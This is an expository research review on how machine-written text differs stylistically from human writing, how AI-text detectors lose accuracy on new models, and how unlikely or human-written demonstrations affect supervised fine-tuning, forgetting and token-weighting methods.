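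Alibaba's models changed less. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5 still detected 86 per cent of the rewrites by Qwen3.8. Machine style seems to change in occasional jumps. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on all of a company's earlier versions and tested them on the next one. For 18 of 20 versions, the classifier detected more than 85 per cent of the rewrites. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6 per cent, and Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta, at 3.8 per cent. These two versions also differed most from their company's earlier models in word frequencies.

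Text that a detector labels as human can still differ from human writing in ways the detector has not yet learned. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, and Pangram labelled 66 per cent of the model's abstracts as fully human. A later version of Pangram did much better, presumably because the company had added examples from the new model to its training data.

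### Evidence that the gap is narrowing

Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, compared 100 comments that people had submitted to Japanese government agencies with 50 comments from each of seven models. They had expected OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to be closer to the human comments than the older GPT-4o, but on their combined measure both models had an average distance of 0.505 from them. The newer model was slightly closer in its phrase patterns (0.603 against 0.615) and slightly further away in its function words and sequences of parts of speech. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, sees evidence that the gap is narrowing and cites this study as finding that o1's style was closer to people's, though its results don't show this.

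Readers' impressions did change. The team showed 403 people one comment from each source, and 59 per cent thought a person had written o1's comment, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-4o's and 45 per cent for the human comment. With only one comment per source, these results may reflect the particular comments more than the models. Still, a model could come to seem more human to readers while its overall distance from human writing stays the same.

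An earlier study by the same group offers better evidence that the gap is narrowing, though the effect is small. *Can we spot fake public comments generated by ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)?* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared the same 100 human comments with comments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 was closer to the human comments on all six measures. Its distance from them was 0.79 in phrase patterns, against 0.82 for GPT-3.5, and 0.63 in function words, against 0.66. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation among individual texts, which was 0.04 or 0.05 on these measures.

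Across the two studies, the distance in phrase patterns falls from 0.79 for GPT-4 to about 0.6 for GPT-4o and o1, but some of that fall could come from text length alone. The newer models' comments were nearly 50% longer than GPT-4's. Shorter texts give noisier estimates of how often a writer uses each pattern, and noise makes any two texts look further apart.

### Default style and prompted style

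All of these comparisons except the continuation benchmark concern a model's default style, and a model may be able to write quite differently. In their 2024 study, Zaitsu and colleagues also gave the models a human comment and asked for one with similar content and style. GPT-3.5's distance in phrase patterns fell from 0.82 to 0.77 and GPT-4's from 0.79 to 0.75, so one example reduced the distance more than switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. Some of the imitations overlapped with the human comments, but a classifier could still identify most of the imitations.

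Imitating a particular person is harder. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. Each model received three product reviews by one Amazon customer and had to write a review of a different kind of product in the same style. The researchers measured the distance between reviews with a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together. For scale, two reviews by the same customer were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different customers were 0.371 apart.

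Gemini 3 Pro's imitations had an average distance of 0.300 from the customer's reviews and Claude Opus 4.5's had 0.377, while the other four models' averages were between 0.45 and 0.49. Most of the models wrote reviews that were less like the customer's than a stranger's would have been. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. About 700 of its sentences matched the customers' own exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same customers, and an instruction not to copy made little difference. All six models belong to one generation, so these results don't show a trend. But because models of the same age can differ widely in their distance from the people they imitate, the choice of which models to compare could easily create or hide one.

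Default style probably matters more for the text that accumulates online and in training data, since most users, as Milička and colleagues point out, don't try different models and prompts to get a particular style. But a model's ability to write in other styles affects how likely human text is under that model. A model that can continue a human document in the author's style must assign that style a reasonable probability, given enough of the document.

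### Are people changing too?

The gap could also shrink if people start to write more like models. Gude and colleagues found no sign of this in *The New York Times*, where grammatical and lexical variety barely changed between the two periods. Scientific writing has changed more. In studies reviewed by Kendro and colleagues, abstracts by native and non-native speakers of English have become more alike since chatbots arrived, and non-native speakers' vocabulary has become markedly more varied.

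Authors may have picked up these changes as new habits, or they may have let a model write or edit the text. Changes in the use of particular words suggest that people at least react to what they hear about models. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of abstracts by Geng and Trotta, who found that "delve" and "intricate" became much rarer once researchers had identified them as typical of ChatGPT. Less conspicuous words that models favour kept spreading. Authors may have been removing the well-known words from machine-written drafts, which would make the text look more human without reducing the models' part in it.

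Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had affected up to 22 per cent of content in computer science papers by September 2024 and at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published that year. The share of abstracts was about 40 per cent in some combinations of country and field. These figures include text that a model only edited, and they are now two years old. They also can't be applied to the web as a whole, where authors, purposes and incentives differ.

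When a detector is used to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, the estimate can fall just because people switch to a new model. Suppose models write 30 per cent of new pages, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human pages. It will report a share of about 30 per cent. If everyone then switches to a model that the detector catches only 3.8 per cent of the time, the rate for Muse-Glimmer in the experiment on abstracts, the reported share falls to about 2 per cent, although models still write 30 per cent of new pages.

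Machine text in supposedly human collections also distorts measurements of style. If models wrote a fifth of a collection, its average on any feature would be a fifth of the way from the human average to the model average, so the measured gap would be a fifth too small. Nieth and colleagues avoided this by using only older texts, as did Nakajima and Mizuno, whose human abstracts date from 2009 to 2018. But old texts can't be used to measure how people write now.

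People's writing also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Cao and colleagues followed 412 academics, bloggers and journalists over at least five years each and had three models write matching texts for every year. For 75 to 85 per cent of these writers, content shifted more from year to year than it did in the models' texts, even though the models received the same topics. Vocabulary, however, shifted more in the models' texts. A released model does not change, but people move on to new concerns, so the gap may grow even if nobody builds a new model.

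On present evidence, the gap has grown only on some measures, and only for some kinds of English prose that assistants write by default. The strongest evidence of growth is in the vocabulary of ChatGPT's essays between GPT-3.5 and the models of early 2025. In news writing, the change may be due to post-training rather than the passage of time, and the Japanese studies found little change in either direction. None of these comparisons includes GPT-5 or any later model. OpenAI's style changed sharply with GPT-5, so earlier trends are a weak basis for predicting how far today's models' writing is from human writing.

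## What does an unlikely demonstration do to a model during fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning corrects a model most on the tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability, so an unusual demonstration changes the model more than a familiar one and may damage abilities it already has. Several research groups have tried to prevent this damage by giving unlikely tokens less weight, and some of their methods leave unusual human demonstrations with almost no influence.

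### One training step

At each position in a demonstration, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

The loss at that position, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss, is −ln p, the surprise of the token that the demonstrator wrote. Differentiating the loss gives the push that training exerts on each logit:

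push on the demonstrated token = 1 − p

push on any other token = −(that token's probability)

The push on the demonstrated token is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. The push can never exceed 1, whereas surprise has no upper limit. A token with a probability of one in a million has three times the surprise of a token with a probability of 0.01 but almost the same push, so one bizarre word cannot dominate a training step.

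In the earlier noon-meeting example, the model gave "start", "begin" and "open" probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, while the probabilities among people were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a demonstrator writes "open", the push is +0.98 on "open", −0.90 on "start" and −0.08 on "begin". Averaged over many demonstrators, the push is −0.40 on "start", +0.22 on "begin" and +0.18 on "open". Each average is people's probability for the word minus the model's, so the averages all reach zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Given enough demonstrations, ordinary SFT teaches a model how people vary as well as what they usually write.

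By the same arithmetic, the average gradient is zero when a model trains on text it wrote itself (on-policy data), because its own probabilities take the place of people's. Such text moves the model in a consistent direction only if someone selects among its answers, for example by keeping the correct ones.

Most training sets contain only one demonstration per prompt. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss treats each demonstrated token as the only right one, although a prompt may have many good answers. After several passes over the data, a model can lower its loss by memorising the demonstrator's particular word choices, such as "open".

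A training step also affects the model's predictions for other texts, because it changes the weights that produce all of them. Researchers call the loss of existing abilities during later training catastrophic forgetting.

### Confident conflicts

*RAFT* (2026), which proposes a way of training models on specialist subjects, attributes forgetting partly to style. It argues that training a model on answers far from its natural way of writing shifts its weights abruptly and overwrites earlier knowledge.

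In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the damage to a narrower group of tokens, which they call confident conflicts. At these positions the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, so its entropy is low, but the demonstration contains another. For example, a model may predict "ball" where the demonstration has "truncated icosahedron". They compared training answers with text sampled from a model. The sampled tokens were either probable or came at positions where the model's entropy was high, while the training answers also contained a cluster of confident conflicts. When they left out the tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both entropy and probability, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks.

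It is not obvious why an unlikely token should do more harm when the model is confident in a different one. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.01, the push on it is 0.99 however the remaining probability is spread, and only the pushes on the other tokens differ. A single alternative with probability 0.99 gets a push of −0.99, whereas 99 alternatives with probability 0.01 get −0.01 each. The overall size of the push (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 1.4 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, a modest difference.

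The size of the logit gap that repeated training has to close may matter more. The single rival's logit starts 4.6 above the demonstrated token's, while the 99 rivals start level with it. Diao and colleagues argue that the weights must change substantially to fit conflicts, and that these changes can overwrite what the model needs elsewhere. Their masking experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly.

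The team's own method, which is gentler than masking, multiplies each token's loss by the entropy at that position, computed over the 20 most likely tokens and scaled between 0 and 1. Ordinary SFT on about 19,000 maths answers raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average maths score from 43.8 to 66.5 but lowered its average on three general benchmarks from 84.8 to 81.6. With entropy weighting, the maths average was 65.5 and the general average was 83.7.

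For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the team also tried discarding the 15 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy. This prevented forgetting, but the maths score fell from 68.3 before fine-tuning to 65.6, whereas entropy weighting raised it to 69.3. Some of the discarded tokens were evidently needed for training.

All the maths answers came from another language model, Qwen3-235B, so confident conflicts are not specific to human writing. The experiments don't show how common these conflicts are in human demonstrations. Li, Shi and colleagues found that post-trained models spread their probability about as widely on human text as base models do. This suggests that many unlikely human words come at positions where the model is uncertain. On Diao and colleagues' account, those words should do less harm.

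### Correct answers in another style

A demonstration can cause forgetting even if it contains no mistakes. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple classifier in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. For each prompt, one of two meanings is correct, and the model can express each meaning with any of several tokens. The teacher always gives the correct meaning but prefers some tokens to others. SFT trains the model to copy these preferences, while reinforcement learning rewards any token with the correct meaning. For a given model and prompt, both methods push the model's scores for the two meanings in the same direction, but SFT also changes the model's preferences among tokens with the same meaning.

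These preferences can cause errors because the model outputs the single token with the highest score. Suppose a teacher always writes "yes" for one meaning but alternates between "no", "nope" and "nah" for the other. On the new task's prompts, SFT gives "yes" a high score but splits the increase for the other meaning among three tokens. On some prompts, "yes" can then score higher than each of those three tokens, even though the average score for the "no" meaning is higher than the average for the "yes" meaning.

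The proof assumes that the model initially makes no errors on an earlier task and has no preference among equivalent tokens. It also assumes that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. Under these conditions, SFT causes errors on both tasks for a limited period of training, while reinforcement learning causes none.

This source of error disappears if the teacher has no preference among equivalent tokens. In the classifier, the harm comes from a teacher's fixed habits, and variety is harmless. This favours demonstrations from many different people, but only weakly, because real assistants start with strong habits of their own.

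### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for SFT and for reinforcement learning. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained by SFT.

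The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

The image experiment also showed that SFT can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it uses the correct labels that keep the model closest to its starting point. The team could work out which labels those were because the task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label was correct for an even digit.

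Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers comes close to this ideal. Suppose that a checker rejects "start" in the running example and accepts the other two words. The accepted completions are then 80 per cent "begin" and 20 per cent "open", the same 4:1 ratio as before. The KL divergence from this distribution to the original model is 2.3 nats, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution of accepted answers has a lower one. A teacher who always wrote "open" would be just as correct but 3.9 nats away. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the team's best predictor, but in the image experiment it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

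*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. SFT on answers from a larger Llama model raised its accuracy by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing reinforcement learning's penalty for drifting from the starting model usually made little difference, so the on-policy data is the most likely explanation.

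However, training on probable text was not enough to prevent forgetting. The team also ran SFT on correct answers that each model had written before training began. After training this way on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's answers. The self-written answers were on-policy only at the start, because the model changed with every step while the answers stayed fixed. When the team generated new answers before each pass over the data, there was little or no forgetting.

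An answer's low likelihood under the starting model therefore cannot be the only cause of forgetting. KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across models, methods and tasks.

Some developers now protect a model during fine-tuning by mixing its own answers into the other training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built by training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on data that included the unmodified Nemotron model's answers. The quality of such answers still matters. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a model answer prompts from earlier tasks and trains it again on the answers that score well. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay of old examples.

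### Smaller steps

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that off-policy data causes the forgetting. They repeated experiments by Chen and colleagues, and others from a later paper by Shenfeld's group, with different training settings. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, and smaller batches allow more updates in the same two passes over the data. On tool use, the gentler version of SFT scored 1.03 points lower, or one question out of 97, but retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. On the MMLU task that had caused Llama 3.1 8B to lose 38.5 points, another SFT setting matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting.

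The question remains partly open because the other groups had also varied their settings. Chen and colleagues found that SFT with a lower learning rate forgot less but could not reach the same accuracy, even with more passes over the data. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, and they chose settings by what the model retained as well as what it learned. Developers who pick the version with the highest score on the new task may accept a lot of forgetting for a tiny gain. Diao and colleagues used one learning rate and ten passes for every method, so gentler SFT might have narrowed their gap as well.

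A lower learning rate shrinks the updates from likely and unlikely tokens by the same factor, so the unlikely words in a human demonstration keep their relative influence.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

Other remedies shrink the push mainly for unlikely tokens. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loss −ln p with −p, which multiplies the push by the token's probability and makes it p(1 − p). The earlier Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) does essentially the same. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that favours tokens of middling probability. Only comparisons within a column of the table matter, since the learning rate scales the whole column.

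| Probability of demonstrated token | Push under ordinary SFT | Push with probability weighting | Push under InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Under ordinary SFT, a token with a probability of 0.01 pulls on the model about twice as hard as one with a probability of 0.5. With probability weighting, it pulls about 1/25 as hard. Xie and colleagues describe such differences by the target each loss sets for the model. If the demonstrator writes "open" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.02, the target is 1 under ordinary SFT and just under 0.04 with probability weighting.

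Whether the weighting helps depends on how well the model already predicts the training answers. Before fine-tuning, the models that Li, Qiu and colleagues examined gave the tokens of maths answers an average probability of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for medical answers and 0.01 for puzzles built from words drawn with keyboard characters. On maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7 per cent accuracy after ordinary SFT and 36.5 per cent with probability weighting. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 per cent after ordinary SFT and none with the weighting. The two methods did about equally well on medical questions.

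In the maths experiments, the least likely 10 per cent of tokens caused most of ordinary SFT's shortfall, and training on only the most likely 10 per cent beat training on all of them. Such demonstrations probably do more to bring out abilities a strong model already has than to teach it new ones. The team also trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on general instructions, and the weighting helped more as size grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. If that trend continues, developers of the strongest models will have the most reason to give less weight to unlikely words in human demonstrations.

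Probability weighting also changes what a model learns from the variety among human demonstrations. The next table shows the average push on each word in the running example when all the demonstrations are human.

| Word | Among people | Under the model | Ordinary SFT | Probability weighting | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.40 | +0.020 | −0.11 |
| begin | 0.3 | 0.08 | +0.22 | −0.014 | +0.09 |
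| open | 0.2 | 0.02 | +0.18 | −0.006 | +0.02 |

Training on human demonstrations with probability weighting makes the model write even less like people. The model already uses "start" too often, and the weighting raises that word's probability and lowers the others'. The average loss is lowest when the model always writes the word people use most often. Sabbaghi and colleagues observed something similar in practice, as the entropy of models trained with DFT fell almost to zero.

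This narrowing can make DFT look better than it is in some tests. When Sabbaghi and colleagues always took the most likely token, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 61.6 per cent of a set of maths problems after ordinary SFT and 59.2 per cent after DFT. With eight random attempts at each problem, it solved 81.1 per cent at least once after SFT and 77.0 per cent after DFT. DFT scored higher when each problem got a single random attempt, because its answers varied little and random sampling lowered its score less. For the 7-billion-parameter version, however, DFT led clearly even without random sampling (65.4 per cent against 53.4).

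InfoSFT starts from the question of which weights teach the most for a given KL divergence from the starting model. If developers knew how often an expert would write each token, the best update would move the model's probability for the demonstrated token to the expert's. They don't know this, so InfoSFT uses a constant of 0.93 in place of the expert's probability:

weight = p × [ln(0.93 / 0.07) − ln(p / (1 − p))]

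The weight is zero if the bracketed term is negative. Multiplying the weight by 1 − p gives the push, which is largest for tokens with a probability of about a third.

The constant 0.93 is close to the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their own correct answers, and it may suit human writing less well. In the example, InfoSFT moves the model towards people's word choices. But if the model already matched them exactly, InfoSFT would still push "start" up by about 0.09, so the model would settle on a narrower mix of words than people use.

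In the maths tests above, InfoSFT beat both SFT and DFT, but it did less well when a model had to learn something very unlikely. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning set off by special markers, a format that the model hardly ever produced. The model solved 43.7 per cent of a set of competition problems before training, 52.4 per cent after two passes of ordinary SFT, 47.5 per cent after InfoSFT and 38.1 per cent after DFT. On a harder set, one pass of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT did best. A model may likewise need some ordinary SFT to learn a distinctly human way of writing before a method such as InfoSFT can refine it.

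### What probability cannot tell apart

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.01 to one token in each of three demonstrations. The first is a typing error, the second is the name of a person who took office after the model's training data ended, and the third is a plain word where the model nearly always writes a stock phrase. A developer would want to drop the error, teach the name, and keep the plain word for its human style. Ordinary SFT gives all three tokens the same push of 0.99, and probability weighting gives all three the same push of 0.0099. Xie and colleagues also object to probability weighting because a low probability can mean either a doubtful label or missing knowledge.

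Entropy separates some cases that probability does not. When a model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.01, entropy weighting reduces the push towards that token to about 0.02 if a single rival has the other 0.99, but leaves it near 0.99 if the rest is spread evenly over a hundred tokens. But the tokens that conflict with confident predictions are a mixture, and in Diao and colleagues' maths data they were largely specific names, rare technical terms and noise. The team warns that its method would hinder the correction of outdated facts and protect errors in which the model is confident. It would also protect the model's confident stylistic habits.

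Another model can supply some of the missing information. When the demonstrated token is unlikely, Xie and colleagues' own method takes much of its target from a blend of the model's predictions and those of a teacher model. A good teacher may assign a high probability to the new name and a low one to the typing error. The teacher is less likely to help with the plain word, because a teacher that is also an assistant may assign a higher probability to the same stock phrase.

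Several human answers to the same prompt would be more informative than one. Among ten demonstrations, a typing error would usually occur once, while a new fact or a common human wording would recur. In the running example, about three people in ten would write "begin", and a developer could see that the model assigns the word too little probability. A good writer's unusual but deliberate choice would still appear only once, so counting could not distinguish it from a mistake.

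## Do models learn less from human demonstrations than from machine-written ones?

Fine-tuning changes a model most where the model gives the demonstration a low probability, but a large change doesn't necessarily make the model better at the task. In maths and coding, models have usually learned to solve more problems when trained on machine-written solutions than on human ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the models find human text less likely. In fiction, fine-tuning on human writing has worked very well.

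### The familiarity hypothesis

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, noticed that small models often did better after fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on human answers to the same questions. The machine-written answers also had lower average perplexity under the small models before training. The researchers proposed that language models are familiar with each other's answers and learn better from familiar text.

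The comparison used five datasets with full solutions written by people: GSM8K (school maths problems in words), algebra problems from the MATH collection, ECQA (common-sense questions with explanations), and the coding sets MBPP and HumanEval. The training sets had 1,000 examples each for the first three, 374 for MBPP and 82 for HumanEval. The student models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat, both post-trained. The table gives the percentage of test problems each student solved after training on each kind of answer.

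| Task | Mistral, human | Mistral, GPT-4 | Mistral, Claude | Llama, human | Llama, GPT-4 | Llama, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Algebra | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| MBPP | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

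Training on GPT-4's answers worked better than training on human ones in all ten comparisons, and training on Claude's did in nine. The advantage was large for Mistral in maths but small in several other cases. On HumanEval, Llama's gain from GPT-4's answers was about two problems out of 164.

Before fine-tuning, Mistral solved 41.3 per cent of the GSM8K problems and 18.5 per cent of the algebra problems. Training on the human solutions therefore added only about 2 points on each, while training on GPT-4's added 18 and 12. The human explanations helped much more on ECQA, where they raised Mistral's accuracy from 50.4 to 68.0 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for GPT-4's.

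Some of the largest differences appeared on tasks outside the training set. After training on human algebra solutions, Mistral solved only 26.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems, well below its starting point, whereas training on GPT-4's algebra solutions raised its score to 55.3 per cent. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 35.0 to 13.2 per cent after training on the human ECQA explanations. In both cases, training on human demonstrations of one task made the model worse at another, which resembles the forgetting described in the previous section.

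### Detail, wording and content

GPT-4's solutions were more detailed than the human ones, averaging 327 tokens on the algebra problems compared with 162. To test whether detail explained the results, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write even longer step-by-step solutions, averaging 452 tokens. Mistral's algebra accuracy was 23.9 per cent after training on these and 30.2 per cent after training on GPT-4's ordinary answers, so extra detail can evidently lower accuracy.

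GPT-4 also expanded the human solutions step by step while imitating their style. On GSM8K, Mistral scored 50.6 per cent when trained on the expanded solutions, compared with 43.4 per cent on the originals and 59.7 per cent on GPT-4's own. The expansion closed about 7 points of the 16-point gap, so missing detail may account for much of the difference on that task. But GPT-4 wrote the added text, which may have made the solutions more familiar to Mistral as well as more complete. On algebra, the expansion closed less than 2 points of a nearly 10-point gap.

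In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into a low-perplexity training set and a high-perplexity one. Training on the low-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, although the margins on ECQA were mostly small. On algebra, for example, Mistral scored 30.3 per cent after training on the versions of GPT-4's answers with a perplexity of 2.1, and 23.1 per cent after training on those with a perplexity of 4.7.

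This is the paper's best evidence that likelihood itself matters, because a model wrote both sets and the meaning was supposed to stay the same. However, the features that make a paraphrase unlikely may also make it a worse explanation. Perplexity also seems to be only part of the explanation, since even the unlikely versions of GPT-4's GSM8K answers raised Mistral's score to 54.7 per cent, 11 points above its score with human answers.

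The researchers then had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style, and kept only the rewrites that reached the right answer: 74 per cent for GSM8K, 91 per cent for ECQA and 24 per cent for algebra. Trained on these rewrites, Mistral scored 51.0 per cent on GSM8K, against 43.4 with the full set of human originals, and 69.0 per cent on ECQA, against 68.0. For algebra, they also trained a model on the human solutions to the same 240 problems as the kept rewrites. It scored 17.4 per cent, against 19.6 with the rewrites, a difference of about 17 test problems out of 752.

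Familiarity alone does not explain how well Mistral learned, because it did not learn best from its own correct answers. Trained on them, it scored only 44.9 per cent on GSM8K, 15 points less than when trained on GPT-4's answers, and 58.6 per cent on ECQA, 9 points less than when trained on the human explanations. The researchers read Mistral's ECQA answers and found that many reached the right choice by unsound reasoning. Its answers also covered fewer questions, because the researchers left out any question that it failed in five attempts.

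Mistral did much better when it was trained on its own answers after GPT-4 had corrected only the mistakes. It solved 56.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems and 31.4 per cent of the algebra problems. Averaged over all five tasks, the corrected answers led to roughly the same accuracy as GPT-4's own answers, although they were shorter (134 tokens against 165) and had a lower perplexity (2.5 against 3.8). Making the training text even more predictable than GPT-4's therefore brought no consistent benefit.

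These experiments make length alone an unconvincing explanation. But they do not separate the effect of likelihood from the effects of other differences between a strong model's solution and a person's, including organisation, completeness and choice of method.

### Human reasoning and newer models

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared human and machine demonstrations more directly and on a larger model. They asked volunteers who had once competed in mathematics to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in great detail. They then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B either on these solutions or on traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes on the way to an answer. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer. They tested the fine-tuned models on 256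 problems from 2024 and 2025 competitions, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training examples | Number | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy per attempt | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
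| Answers from a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ traces with wrong final answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% | 33.6% |

The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added headings that marked false starts and new approaches, worked through special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of these revisions helped. The human solutions were nearly as long as the QwQ traces, so length explains little of the difference between them.

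The student model learned as much from traces that ended in a wrong answer as from correct ones, so it was probably not learning mathematical facts from them. Removing common phrases such as "but wait" from the traces also made little difference. Du and colleagues think that the structure of the reasoning matters, and that the volunteers' solutions varied too much in style for a model to pick up a pattern from 50 examples. The low likelihood of the human solutions could also explain the result, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The student may also have had an advantage because the machine-written traces came from a closely related model.

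Human experts also leave out steps that a reader can fill in. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by members of an online maths community to 417 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. After ordinary SFT, the model did very well on the training problems, so the human solutions were not hard to learn, but it did worse on new problems than it had before training. According to the researchers, it had learned to skip steps.

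A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it often needs to write out its working to get a calculation right. Suppose a calculation takes six steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time when it writes them out. It then reaches the correct result about 89 per cent of the time. If it skips straight to the result, as an expert does when writing "solving the quadratic, we obtain", it may be right only 40 per cent of the time. SFT on the expert's solution makes the model more likely to skip the steps without making it any better at calculating the result when it does.

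Mendes and colleagues therefore showed the model each human solution and had it write a full version in its own words. These versions were about four times as long as the originals. But a model trained on them with ordinary SFT also scored well on the training problems and poorly on new ones. A model that can see the solution tends to force its reasoning towards the known result, and the trained model learned to do the same. So the researchers changed the training objective to penalise the leaps that a model would make if it had seen only the intermediate results.

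The new objective raised the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent on recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. On two harder sets, the chance rose from 41.0 to 46.0 per cent and from 33.5 to 37.8 per cent. The objective did not consistently improve results with a single attempt.

This improvement depended on the human content. When the model wrote its own solutions with only the final answer as a hint, training on them lowered its performance, although the text was at least as familiar to it. Training on the expanded human solutions also worked about as well as training on the same amount of text from Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. A human demonstration can therefore contain something useful that the model cannot produce itself, even when the model learns poorly from the original wording.

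Two broader studies are consistent with the familiarity hypothesis but don't test it closely. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that the perplexity of the training data consistently predicted how well fine-tuning worked. However, predictable training data may also be clearer or more correct, which could explain the correlation. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports large gains from replacing the original answers in several datasets with a model's answers to the same questions. It attributes the gains to better formatting and reasoning, and does not mention familiarity.

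### Unlikely text that does little harm

The strongest evidence against perplexity as the cause comes from experiments in May 2026. Researchers trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on other models' answers to everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. They then tested each trained model on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The models mostly kept their scores for general knowledge and for following instructions, but some got much worse at maths, even after the researchers had removed the few maths questions from the training data.

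Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also made Qwen models worse at maths, although both teachers were stronger than the students, so copying a weaker teacher does not fully explain the loss.

The perplexity of a teacher's answers under the student correlated only weakly with how much ability the student lost after training on them. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less harm. The researchers also had models answer like a pirate, then trained them on these answers without the pirate instruction. This caused little or no loss of ability, except on the instruction-following test, which penalises some features of pirate talk.

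The researchers think the damage comes from an unfamiliar style of reasoning. Reinforcement learning has taught each student its own habits for laying out, checking and formatting the steps of a solution. Chat answers from another model pull the student towards different habits, which it uses less well. Number lists contain no reasoning to copy, and a model talking like a pirate presumably still reasons in its own way.

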